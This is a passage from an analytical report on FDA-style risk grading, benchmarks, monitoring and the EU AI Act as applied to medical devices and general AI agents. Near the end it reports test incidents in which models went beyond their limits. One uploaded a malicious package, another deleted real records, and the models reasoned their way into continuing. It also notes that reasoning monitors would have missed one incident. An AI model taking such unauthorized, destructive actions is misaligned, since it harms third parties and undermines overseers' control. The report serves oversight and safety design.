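| Generalizability | Consistency | The same answer when testers repeat or reword a question |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent or literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | Noticing a tool's errors, and stopping for a person before irreversible steps |

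Makers wouldn't have to test every element. The choice would depend on the device's intended use and risk.

The FDA would apply these tests to the deployed system and wouldn't accept a score for the foundation model alone. In the triage study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the same models' error rates changed with the wording of the message and the form of the answer. This suggests that a product could do badly even if it is built on a model that does well in its developer's tests.

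A regulator can test software on far more cases than it could test a doctor on. If a device made no dangerous errors in 3,000 independent test cases, a regulator could be about 95% confident that its rate of such errors was below 1 in 1,000 (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05). That holds only for cases like those in the test, so testing a device on a thousand variations of a textbook heart attack would reveal little about how it handles an unusual one.

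A regulator would also need to set a minimum score for each safety element, because a high average can hide a low score on one of them. A device that scored 95% on nine elements and 40% on recognizing emergencies would still average 89.5%.

The FDA wants makers to set their test methods and passing scores in advance, and to use graders who are independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The same expectation would apply to a language model used as a grader. Such a grader could make the same mistakes as the device even if it came from another company, so people would have to check a sample of its grades.

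### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results may not carry over to real care, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients. For an app that advises people with asthma whether to seek emergency care, they might look like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** researchers run the app on messages that real patients sent in the past.
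2. **Shadow deployment:** the app runs in a working clinic, but its outputs stay hidden and don't affect care.
3. **Standardized patients:** trained actors describe an asthma attack to the app.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge how the app handled real cases.
5. **Prospective study:** patients use the app and researchers follow what happens, sometimes in a randomized trial.

The FDA thinks some devices might not need a prospective study. Skipping one is hardest to justify when patients use the product alone. Past messages and shadow deployment can show whether the advice was right but not whether anyone would have followed it. Actors know which symptoms to report, but many participants in Bean and colleagues' study left out important information in their first message.

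Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so evaluators also need something to compare the device with. The FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician in practice. A panel with time to discuss a case will probably do better than a median clinician on a busy day, so a device could match the clinician but fall short of the panel. Neither standard compares the device with the alternative for a patient at Bergman's rural clinic, who might otherwise wait weeks for an appointment.

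Lenz considers these methods reasonable but thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Verification checks that a product meets its design requirements, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. Lenz's more serious criticism is that the FDA doesn't discuss how makers of generative devices should write the design requirements, which are supposed to determine the pass marks. If the asthma app has to catch 95% of emergencies, someone needs a reason for choosing 95% instead of 90% or 99%.

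### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks at authorization, in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. One argument for this is that a generative model can change daily, so by the time a traditional trial ends, the tool may no longer exist in the form the researchers tested (Stanford Medicine, 2025).

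The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could periodically repeat the benchmarks and compare the results with the original pass marks. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations. The maker could also watch for drift, a gradual change in performance. The FDA asks whether supervisory software could do some of this work and, according to Arnold & Porter, how to divide it among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

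Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly supports accepting less premarket evidence in exchange for monitoring after release. It argues that monitoring catches failures that a premarket study couldn't predict, and that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The first point is right, but monitoring detects a failure only after people have relied on the product, so early users bear the extra risk while the company saves money.

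The extra risk from a faulty update depends on how quickly someone notices the problem. Suppose an app has 100,000 conversations a month, and an update raises its rate of dangerous errors from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, adding 400 dangerous errors a month. If clinicians review 200 random conversations a month, they have a 37% chance of seeing none of these errors (0.995²⁰⁰). Seeing one is weak evidence that the rate rose, because they had an 18% chance of seeing at least one before the update. With 2,000 reviews, they could expect to find about 10 errors instead of 2, a difference that would be hard to overlook. These numbers assume that reviewers recognize every error, and a transcript doesn't show what the patient did next.

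According to Lenz, FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in practice the agency has been reluctant to accept it.

Limiting the number of early users would make the trade safer. Under the licensing proposals, a new system would begin in a few supervised clinics, where a hidden flaw could affect fewer people. Ordinary FDA clearance does not automatically limit early use in this way.

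### When a supplier changes the model

A generative device can change because its maker updates it, its model keeps evolving, or another company updates the foundation model inside it. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls, from a record in the maker's quality system to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan could let the maker make foreseeable changes without a new submission. The maker would repeat the original benchmarks on the changed device and compare the scores.

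A maker can't retest a device after a change it doesn't know about. The FDA therefore asks which mechanisms could help makers detect a supplier's updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as examples. In 2024, Innolitics suggested to the FDA that makers repeat a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes. This test would probably reveal a broad decline, but it could miss a new mistake about a drug that isn't in the test cases.

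Innolitics also advises makers to negotiate the right to keep using one version of a model. This prevents unexpected changes but delays improvements, and it works only while the supplier keeps the old version running.

Performance can also drift without a distinct update, for example if patients start asking different questions. Lenz explains that under current US quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release. Gradual drift might not, so Lenz thinks the rules may need updating.

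The voluntary master file for foundation models is meant to give the FDA information that device makers often lack. The agency would like the file to cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of patients, its safeguards, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the file to an arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to tell a drug maker what is in them, but the FDA needs to know before it can assess the drug.

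The comparison works for confidentiality but less well for stability, since a capsule's recipe usually changes less often than an AI model does. The commitments about updates could therefore be more useful to device makers than the technical description. The FDA recognizes that developers have little incentive to disclose any of this. Innolitics thinks a developer could use good documentation to attract medical customers. That might persuade a company that specializes in health care, but a large developer with hundreds of millions of ordinary users has less to gain.

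### Why competence tests still need tiers

Testing competence still requires classifying uses. The FDA would set the amount of benchmarking and clinical confirmation according to a device's position on its two-axis grid, so companies and reviewers would still have to agree on that position. Likewise, if a license lets a system take histories but not prescribe, someone has decided that prescribing needs stronger evidence.

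The model state law in the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license clinical AI, but it still has risk tiers. It separates informational from autonomous roles, and preventive from critical conditions. These distinctions closely resemble the two scales of the IMDRF matrix.

A mistake in placement can also go unnoticed, because the placement determines how a device is tested. Suppose the maker of the asthma app describes it as a source of general information with limited consequences, and the FDA asks only for a retrospective evaluation. If patients treat the app's answers as instructions, a test on old messages won't show it, so nobody learns that the app belonged higher on the grid. To reduce this problem, the FDA could treat the first placement as provisional. It could require the emergency and scope tests for all conversational devices, then require more testing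 for any device that drifted into giving instructions.

A general-purpose assistant seems the best candidate for a broad exam, because an examiner can test whether it recognizes emergencies without listing everything people use it for. But the FDA could require the exam only if the assistant counted as a medical device.

### Whether exam results predict performance

Exams work for doctors partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. A doctor who can explain how asthma kills will usually recognize a dangerous attack and understand that a frightened patient may leave things out. Years of schooling and clinical training give further reason to expect this. An examiner can therefore infer a lot about a doctor's competence from a few hundred questions.

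The abilities of AI systems can be much more uneven. ChatGPT Health, for example, recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes but under-triaged most of the asthma attacks. In the study by Bean and colleagues, models given the full scenario named a relevant condition far more often than people using the same models did. An exam with complete, well-written cases would have missed most of that problem.

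The FDA's approach partly answers this objection, because it would test escalation, information gathering and communication separately instead of inferring them from medical knowledge. Clinical confirmation could then reveal failures that the benchmarks missed. However, the less testers trust one ability to predict another, the more abilities they have to test. If skill at recognizing strokes doesn't predict skill at recognizing asthma, "recognizing emergencies" is too broad a category, and testers need a list of diseases, which would bring them close to listing uses again.

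The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would accept that outcome. It opposes broad claims of "competency" and wants makers to test how well a device performs its intended tasks under defined conditions. Makers would then report where the device is reliable, where it isn't and what uncertainty remains. The Chamber's examples include gathering relevant information, recognizing when a patient needs more urgent care and responding to new information. The FDA's elements overlap heavily with these tasks, and the agency would also choose them to fit the intended use, so the two positions are closer than their wording suggests.

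The Chamber is right that a pass shouldn't imply general medical skill. Patients may take "licensed" to mean that the software can handle whatever a doctor can. But task-specific testing works only after a company has named the tasks, and the maker of a general assistant hasn't. For such a product, a broad exam with known gaps would be more informative than no exam.

### Leaked and saturated benchmarks

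Public test questions have a further weakness. The FDA lists three problems with them, according to Innolitics: contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness.

Contamination means the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions, but 30% of an exam leaked and it gets all of those right. It would score 79% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), and the extra 9 points would not carry over to the clinic. Saturation means nearly every product scores close to the maximum, so the test no longer separates good products from mediocre ones. An unrepresentative test might have too few older patients or too many clear-cut cases.

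Keeping the questions secret and replacing them often would help with the first two problems. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering having independent third parties maintain test data and carry out parts of the assessment. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across submissions. But every company would have a reason to optimize its product for that exam, and each repeated test could reveal a little more about the questions. Adding new cases from the places where a product will be used would make the exam harder to game. Bergman wants health systems to test AI on their own patients anyway, because a sepsis prediction model from the records company Epic showed that a vendor's good results may not hold locally.

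### Authority and responsibility

In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates medical products, so software that does a doctor's work could fall under both. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and worry about confusion among regulators.

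The FDA could reply that it would only be testing a product before sale, as it already does, and that borrowing ideas from medical exams doesn't turn clearance into a license. This is a good answer for the benchmarks but less convincing for a system that treats patients without a clinician, because someone also has to decide who supervises it and who investigates complaints.

Bergman wants Congress to pass a law that makes federal certification binding on the states but leaves them in control of areas such as supervision and scope of practice. The Cicero Institute would instead have each state assert its own authority over the practice of medicine. If many states did this using different tests, developers could face dozens of exams. Bressman and colleagues would avoid this by leaving premarket assessment to the FDA and giving state medical boards a role in discipline.

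The proposals also differ on who should be responsible for mistakes. Like the provider groups that commented on the FDA's paper, the telehealth group ATA Action wants manufacturers to be accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). Bergman would give the institution that uses the system real responsibility. Bressman and colleagues would divide liability according to the system's autonomy. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable under a restricted license or for riskier functions, and the developer would become liable as the system gained independence.

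Dividing liability by autonomy makes sense because nobody at the clinic can correct a system that acts alone. But it would give the developer less reason to fix errors in a supervised system.

Discipline would also work differently. When a board suspends a doctor, that doctor's patients need someone else, but if it suspended a widely used AI system, every clinic that relied on the system would lose it on the same day. A board might hesitate to do that if some of those clinics, like the one in Bergman's example, had no physician to take over.

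## Applying the grid outside medicine

The two axes of the FDA's grid, activity and consequences, are not tied to medicine. Two hypothetical products, similar to ones companies already sell, can show how well the grid transfers. One is a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code) with access to an online shop's live servers. The other is an assistant that can make payments from a customer's bank account.

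### What the agents do

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis. Both agents fit them easily:

| Position | Coding agent | Payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Shows which server is slow | Lists this month's spending |
| Action-directing information | Tells an engineer to restart the server | Tells the customer to pay a bill today |
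| Supervised action | Restarts the server while an engineer watches | Sends a transfer once the customer confirms it |
| Autonomous action | Restarts the server at 3 a.m. with nobody watching | Pays bills as they arrive |

Only the supervised position needs rewriting, because the FDA's version requires a health care professional. An engineer who knows the servers is a fair equivalent. The payment assistant has no obvious equivalent, since its supervisor is usually a customer who can't tell whether an account number belongs to the electricity company. A bank could treat the customer's confirmation as a weaker form of supervision, or have its fraud staff review unusual payments.

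According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as taking an action, although a diagnosis is only information until someone treats the patient. The same reasoning covers labels that other software acts on. If the coding agent labels a visitor as an attacker and the firewall then blocks that visitor, the labeling counts as an action.

### Severity without a patient

The IMDRF matrix bases severity on the patient's condition, which has no equivalent for a server. The FDA's consequences axis fits AI agents outside medicine better, but it relies on medical consensus about which harms are worse, such as a stroke compared with a rash. Engineers and bankers would need their own measures. Three useful ones are whether anyone can reverse a mistake, how many people it affects and how fast it spreads.

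An engineer can reverse a bad restart in minutes, but if an AI agent deletes the only copy of last year's orders, nobody can recover them. Reversibility also depends on someone noticing in time. A 24-hour window to cancel a bank transfer rarely helps a customer who checks her account once a week.

The number of people affected depends partly on how fast a fault spreads and how fast someone stops it. Suppose a faulty update to the shop's checkout page reaches 1,000 customers a minute, and an engineer takes 20 minutes to notice and stop it. The fault affects 20,000 customers. If the shop had released the update to 1% of customers first, the fault would have affected 200.

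A deployer (the organization that puts an AI system to use) can therefore reduce the severity of a mistake without changing the agent. This makes it unclear whether safeguards should lower the agent's risk tier. The IMDRF avoids the problem by telling makers to categorize software before adding safeguards. A reasonable compromise would be to count a limit that the agent can't change, such as a release cap built into the servers, but not one that exists only as an instruction to the agent.

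These three measures leave out how much each person loses. A wrong transfer of one person's savings can be far worse than a ten-minute outage for 100,000 shoppers. A deployer could call a mistake severe if nobody can reverse it and it either affects many people or costs one person more than they can afford. These thresholds are a matter of judgment, and a bank and a shop might reasonably set them differently.

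### Several positions in one task

Suppose the shop's manager asks the coding agent to fix a slow checkout page. The agent might take these steps:

| Step | Activity | Consequences of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the server logs show | Information | Limited |
| Try a fix on a copy of the database | Autonomous action | Limited |
| Apply the fix to the live database | Autonomous action | Moderate, if a backup exists |
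| Delete old backups to free up space | Autonomous action | Severe |

The manager didn't ask for the last step and may not learn about it until someone needs a backup. If the shop grades the whole product by its most dangerous step, an engineer has to watch the agent read logs. If it grades the product by a typical step, the agent can delete backups unsupervised.

The shop can avoid this by grading each permission. It could let the agent read logs and work on copies freely, require an engineer's approval for changes to the live database, and block the agent's access to the backups. Permissions also ease the intended-use dilemma that chatbots pose for the matrix, because whoever sets up a general agent can list the tools and accounts it can reach, even though nobody can list everything people will ask it to do.

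Some permissions are too broad to grade, such as command-line access, which lets an agent do almost anything on a server, from listing files to erasing them. The alternative is to grade each action just before it happens. For example, classifiers in the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code block dangerous autonomous actions.

Permissions and actions can also be more dangerous when combined. Reading customer records and sending email are each fairly safe, but an agent that can do both can send the records to a stranger. With 20 permissions, there are 190 pairs to consider. Repeated actions cause a similar problem. A limit of $100 per payment still allows fifty payments of $99, or $4,950, so the payment assistant also needs a daily limit.

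Some risks come from connections between products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where one program rates each patient's surgical risk. A second program uses the rating to suggest anesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set its alarm threshold after surgery. An update that makes the first program more accurate could also produce ratings outside the range that the makers of the other two tested. The third program could then perform worse even though nobody had changed it. Grading each program's permissions separately wouldn't reveal this risk.

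### Autonomy levels for general agents

Researchers have written several autonomy scales for agents of any kind. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on how well the agent performs tasks, on the agent's role and on the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and they divide it into five levels:

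| Level | User's role | How the payment assistant might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Fills in a payment form when the customer asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the monthly bills with the customer, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and makes the payments, asking about the customer's preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Pays by itself but asks the customer to approve consequential payments |
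| 5 | Observer | Pays everything, while the customer can only read a log or switch it off |

The autonomy levels don't take severity into account. An agent that pays $3 parking fees and one that invests a pension are both at level 5 if their users can only watch. Feng and colleagues discuss stakes only when considering where each level is suitable. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise and level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that it may be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world.

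Level 4 requires some measure of severity, because the agent has to identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to do reliably. Their separate concept of "agency," an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions, is closer to severity because it depends on which tools the agent has. A program that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy but little agency, so it can't do much damage by itself.

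The scale can therefore serve only as the activity axis of a grid. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents that organizations build for their own use, uses the five levels to measure autonomy. For coding agents, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) adds a useful distinction between who may start a task and who carries it out. An agent that begins work whenever a server slows down needs different limits from one that waits for a request.

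Comparing these levels with the medical ones requires care with definitions. The user in Feng and colleagues' scheme can be another AI agent, so an "approver," unlike the FDA's supervisor, isn't necessarily a person. A level 5 agent has an emergency off-switch, so the IMDRF might call it supervised if someone is watching it. An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues also uses some of the same names differently. *Defining AI Agents* shows that this scale has the AI as a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while Feng and colleagues have the user as a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

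Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. The developer would need to renew the certificate if either changed. To find the level, testers would first let the agent work alone, then gradually increase user involvement until the agent reached a set success rate.

This test doesn't quite match their definition of autonomy as a design choice. An agent that performs poorly but was designed to act alone would fail the first round and could receive a lower level, even though it would still act alone when customers used it. Testers would also need to check what the agent does when it should ask for help and doesn't.

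### How the EU's AI Act classifies systems

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for AI systems, based on their risk, and for general-purpose models, based on their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, October 2026 update).

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. Medical software usually qualifies this way, so device Rule 11 affects its status under the AI Act too. Otherwise, the system's intended purpose must match a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants.

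Neither agent fits the list well. The financial uses in Annex III include assessing people's creditworthiness but not making payments, and an ordinary shop's servers aren't critical infrastructure. An assistant that could empty someone's bank account might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a program that ranks résumés would be covered. The list mainly addresses threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it can't replace a general scale of consequences.

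The Act also treats human oversight differently from the FDA's grid. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that involving a person doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The Act requires oversight once a system is high-risk, so a company can't escape the rules by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Article 6 does exempt some listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, which reintroduces something like the IMDRF's significance scale.

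The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, also cover products without a single purpose. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which would make it high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted them.

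Under device law, a company may avoid regulation by not mentioning medical uses. Under these guidelines, not mentioning a high-risk use would count against the company. That closes a loophole, but it can classify systems oddly. A general coding agent could be high-risk because its developer never ruled out using it to rank job applicants, while its ability to delete a company's data would play no part in the classification. Like the EU's device guidance, the guidelines aren't binding.

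### Who answers for a new purpose

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company uses a general chat system to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't changed the underlying technology.

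Many cases are less clear. Schnurr also considers a company that gives all its employees a general assistant, which some people in human resources use to summarize résumés and compare candidates, though they still rank the candidates themselves. If this use triggered Article 25, a great many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk AI. Otherwise, the assistant could influence hiring without anyone having to meet the high-risk rules.

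The original provider normally has to help the new one. Under the text as amended in July 2026, this includes supplying technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. These duties are stronger than the FDA's suggestion of voluntary files for foundation models. But they don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph still requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access the provider needs.

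Agents make it harder to assign responsibility, because an agent could take on a high-risk task that nobody chose for it. For example, a manager might ask an office agent to find out why a project is late, and the agent might decide to score each employee's performance. Schnurr thinks Article 25 isn't well suited to such cases, because it depends on someone deliberately changing the system's purpose. Grading permissions would help, since the employer could deny the agent access to personnel records.

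The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026. It moved the start date for Annex III uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. European Parliament Research notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026.

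### Grading what a model could do

The Act classifies general-purpose models by capability rather than intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

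Computing power is easy to count but only roughly indicates ability. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years developers could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computation, about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold for this reason.

Developers of advanced models measure abilities more directly in their own safety frameworks. In these frameworks, they link dangerous abilities, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, to stronger safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold for such an ability, the safeguards should apply whatever the developer says the model is for. Feng and colleagues gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as examples in 2025. Both frameworks used the ability to complete certain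 long tasks without help, such as AI research, as a sign of higher risk.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for safety frameworks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider's framework must describe who in the company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risk.

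Misuse shows why a capability threshold is necessary. The shop's coding agent finds security holes so that engineers can fix them, but a thief could use the same skill to break into another company. A definition statement for the agent would describe the shop's purpose, not the thief's, and the severity would depend on a victim unknown to its maker. The AI Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose. Device makers consider misuse, but under the IMDRF's method they do so only after they have determined the category.

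The matrix fits unintended autonomous action even less well, because nobody has a purpose in mind for it. If an agent steals a password to finish a routine task, the theft is neither the maker's intended use nor a user's deliberate misuse. A developer can find out in advance whether the model can do this, and can limit who gets the model or what it can access.

A capability threshold alone can't determine how closely someone should supervise a product. A model that can hack into banks does little harm if it only sorts recipes and has no internet access. Feng and colleagues also criticize treating autonomous success as all or nothing. If one agent can earn money by itself and another can do it only when a user clicks "approve," only the first would pass a test of unaided success. Yet the two pose similar risks if the user always clicks.

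### A simulation connected to the internet

Even a careful grade can be wrong if people are mistaken about the setting. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic's fuller assessment, published in September, added a fourth incident.

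Each test gave the model a fictional target and a secret to retrieve from it. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models were acting autonomously, as the FDA's activity axis defines it. The consequences looked limited because the targets were supposed to be fictional, but they became severe once the models could reach real companies.

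One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, realized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it concluded that its surroundings were real.

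The false instruction doesn't fully explain what happened. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Behavior in a simulation may not match behavior in the real world, which is part of the problem these incidents exposed.

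Feng and colleagues' argument for allowing level 5 agents in a closed environment only works if someone has checked that the environment is closed. Before starting the agent, an operator could try to reach an outside website from the same machine. Software that grades actions needs checking too. Anthropic found that monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. Its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably in tests, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three main incidents.

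The incidents also happened in the kind of test developers use to measure dangerous abilities. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Testing for a dangerous ability is therefore a use with its own risks, and a company should grade the test environment before testing begins.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has asked Anthropic and OpenAI how many safety incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. Those questions make sense whatever purpose the companies had stated for their models.

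### What deployers can do with the grid now

Companies that use agents don't have to wait for the AI Act's high-risk rules or for better capability tests. The shop knows which servers its agent can reach, who would suffer from a mistake and whether a backup works. The model's developer usually knows none of this. The shop could draw up a grid for its agent in an afternoon, and a bank could do the same for its payment assistant:

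| Payment | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under $50, to a company the customer has paid before | The assistant pays and reports it afterward |
| $50 to $500, or any amount to someone new | The customer approves the payment |
| Over $500 to someone new | The customer approves it, and the bank waits a day before sending it |
| Any change to these limits | The assistant can't do it |

The amounts are only examples, and a customer with little money might want lower ones. The bank would have to enforce the rules and the daily limit in its own systems, so that a confused or manipulated assistant couldn't break them.

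Linking supervision to consequences also makes better use of people's time. Suppose the coding agent takes 200 actions a day, and an engineer spends 30 seconds approving each one. That takes 100 minutes, and the engineer will probably soon start approving actions without reading them. If only 10 of the actions could do serious damage, the engineer could review just those in the same 100 minutes and spend 10 minutes on each.

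More time doesn't guarantee that the engineer will catch a mistake, as the studies of physicians showed, so the shop should occasionally plant a harmless error among the 10. It should also log the 190 actions that nobody approves and check a sample, in case some belong in a higher row.
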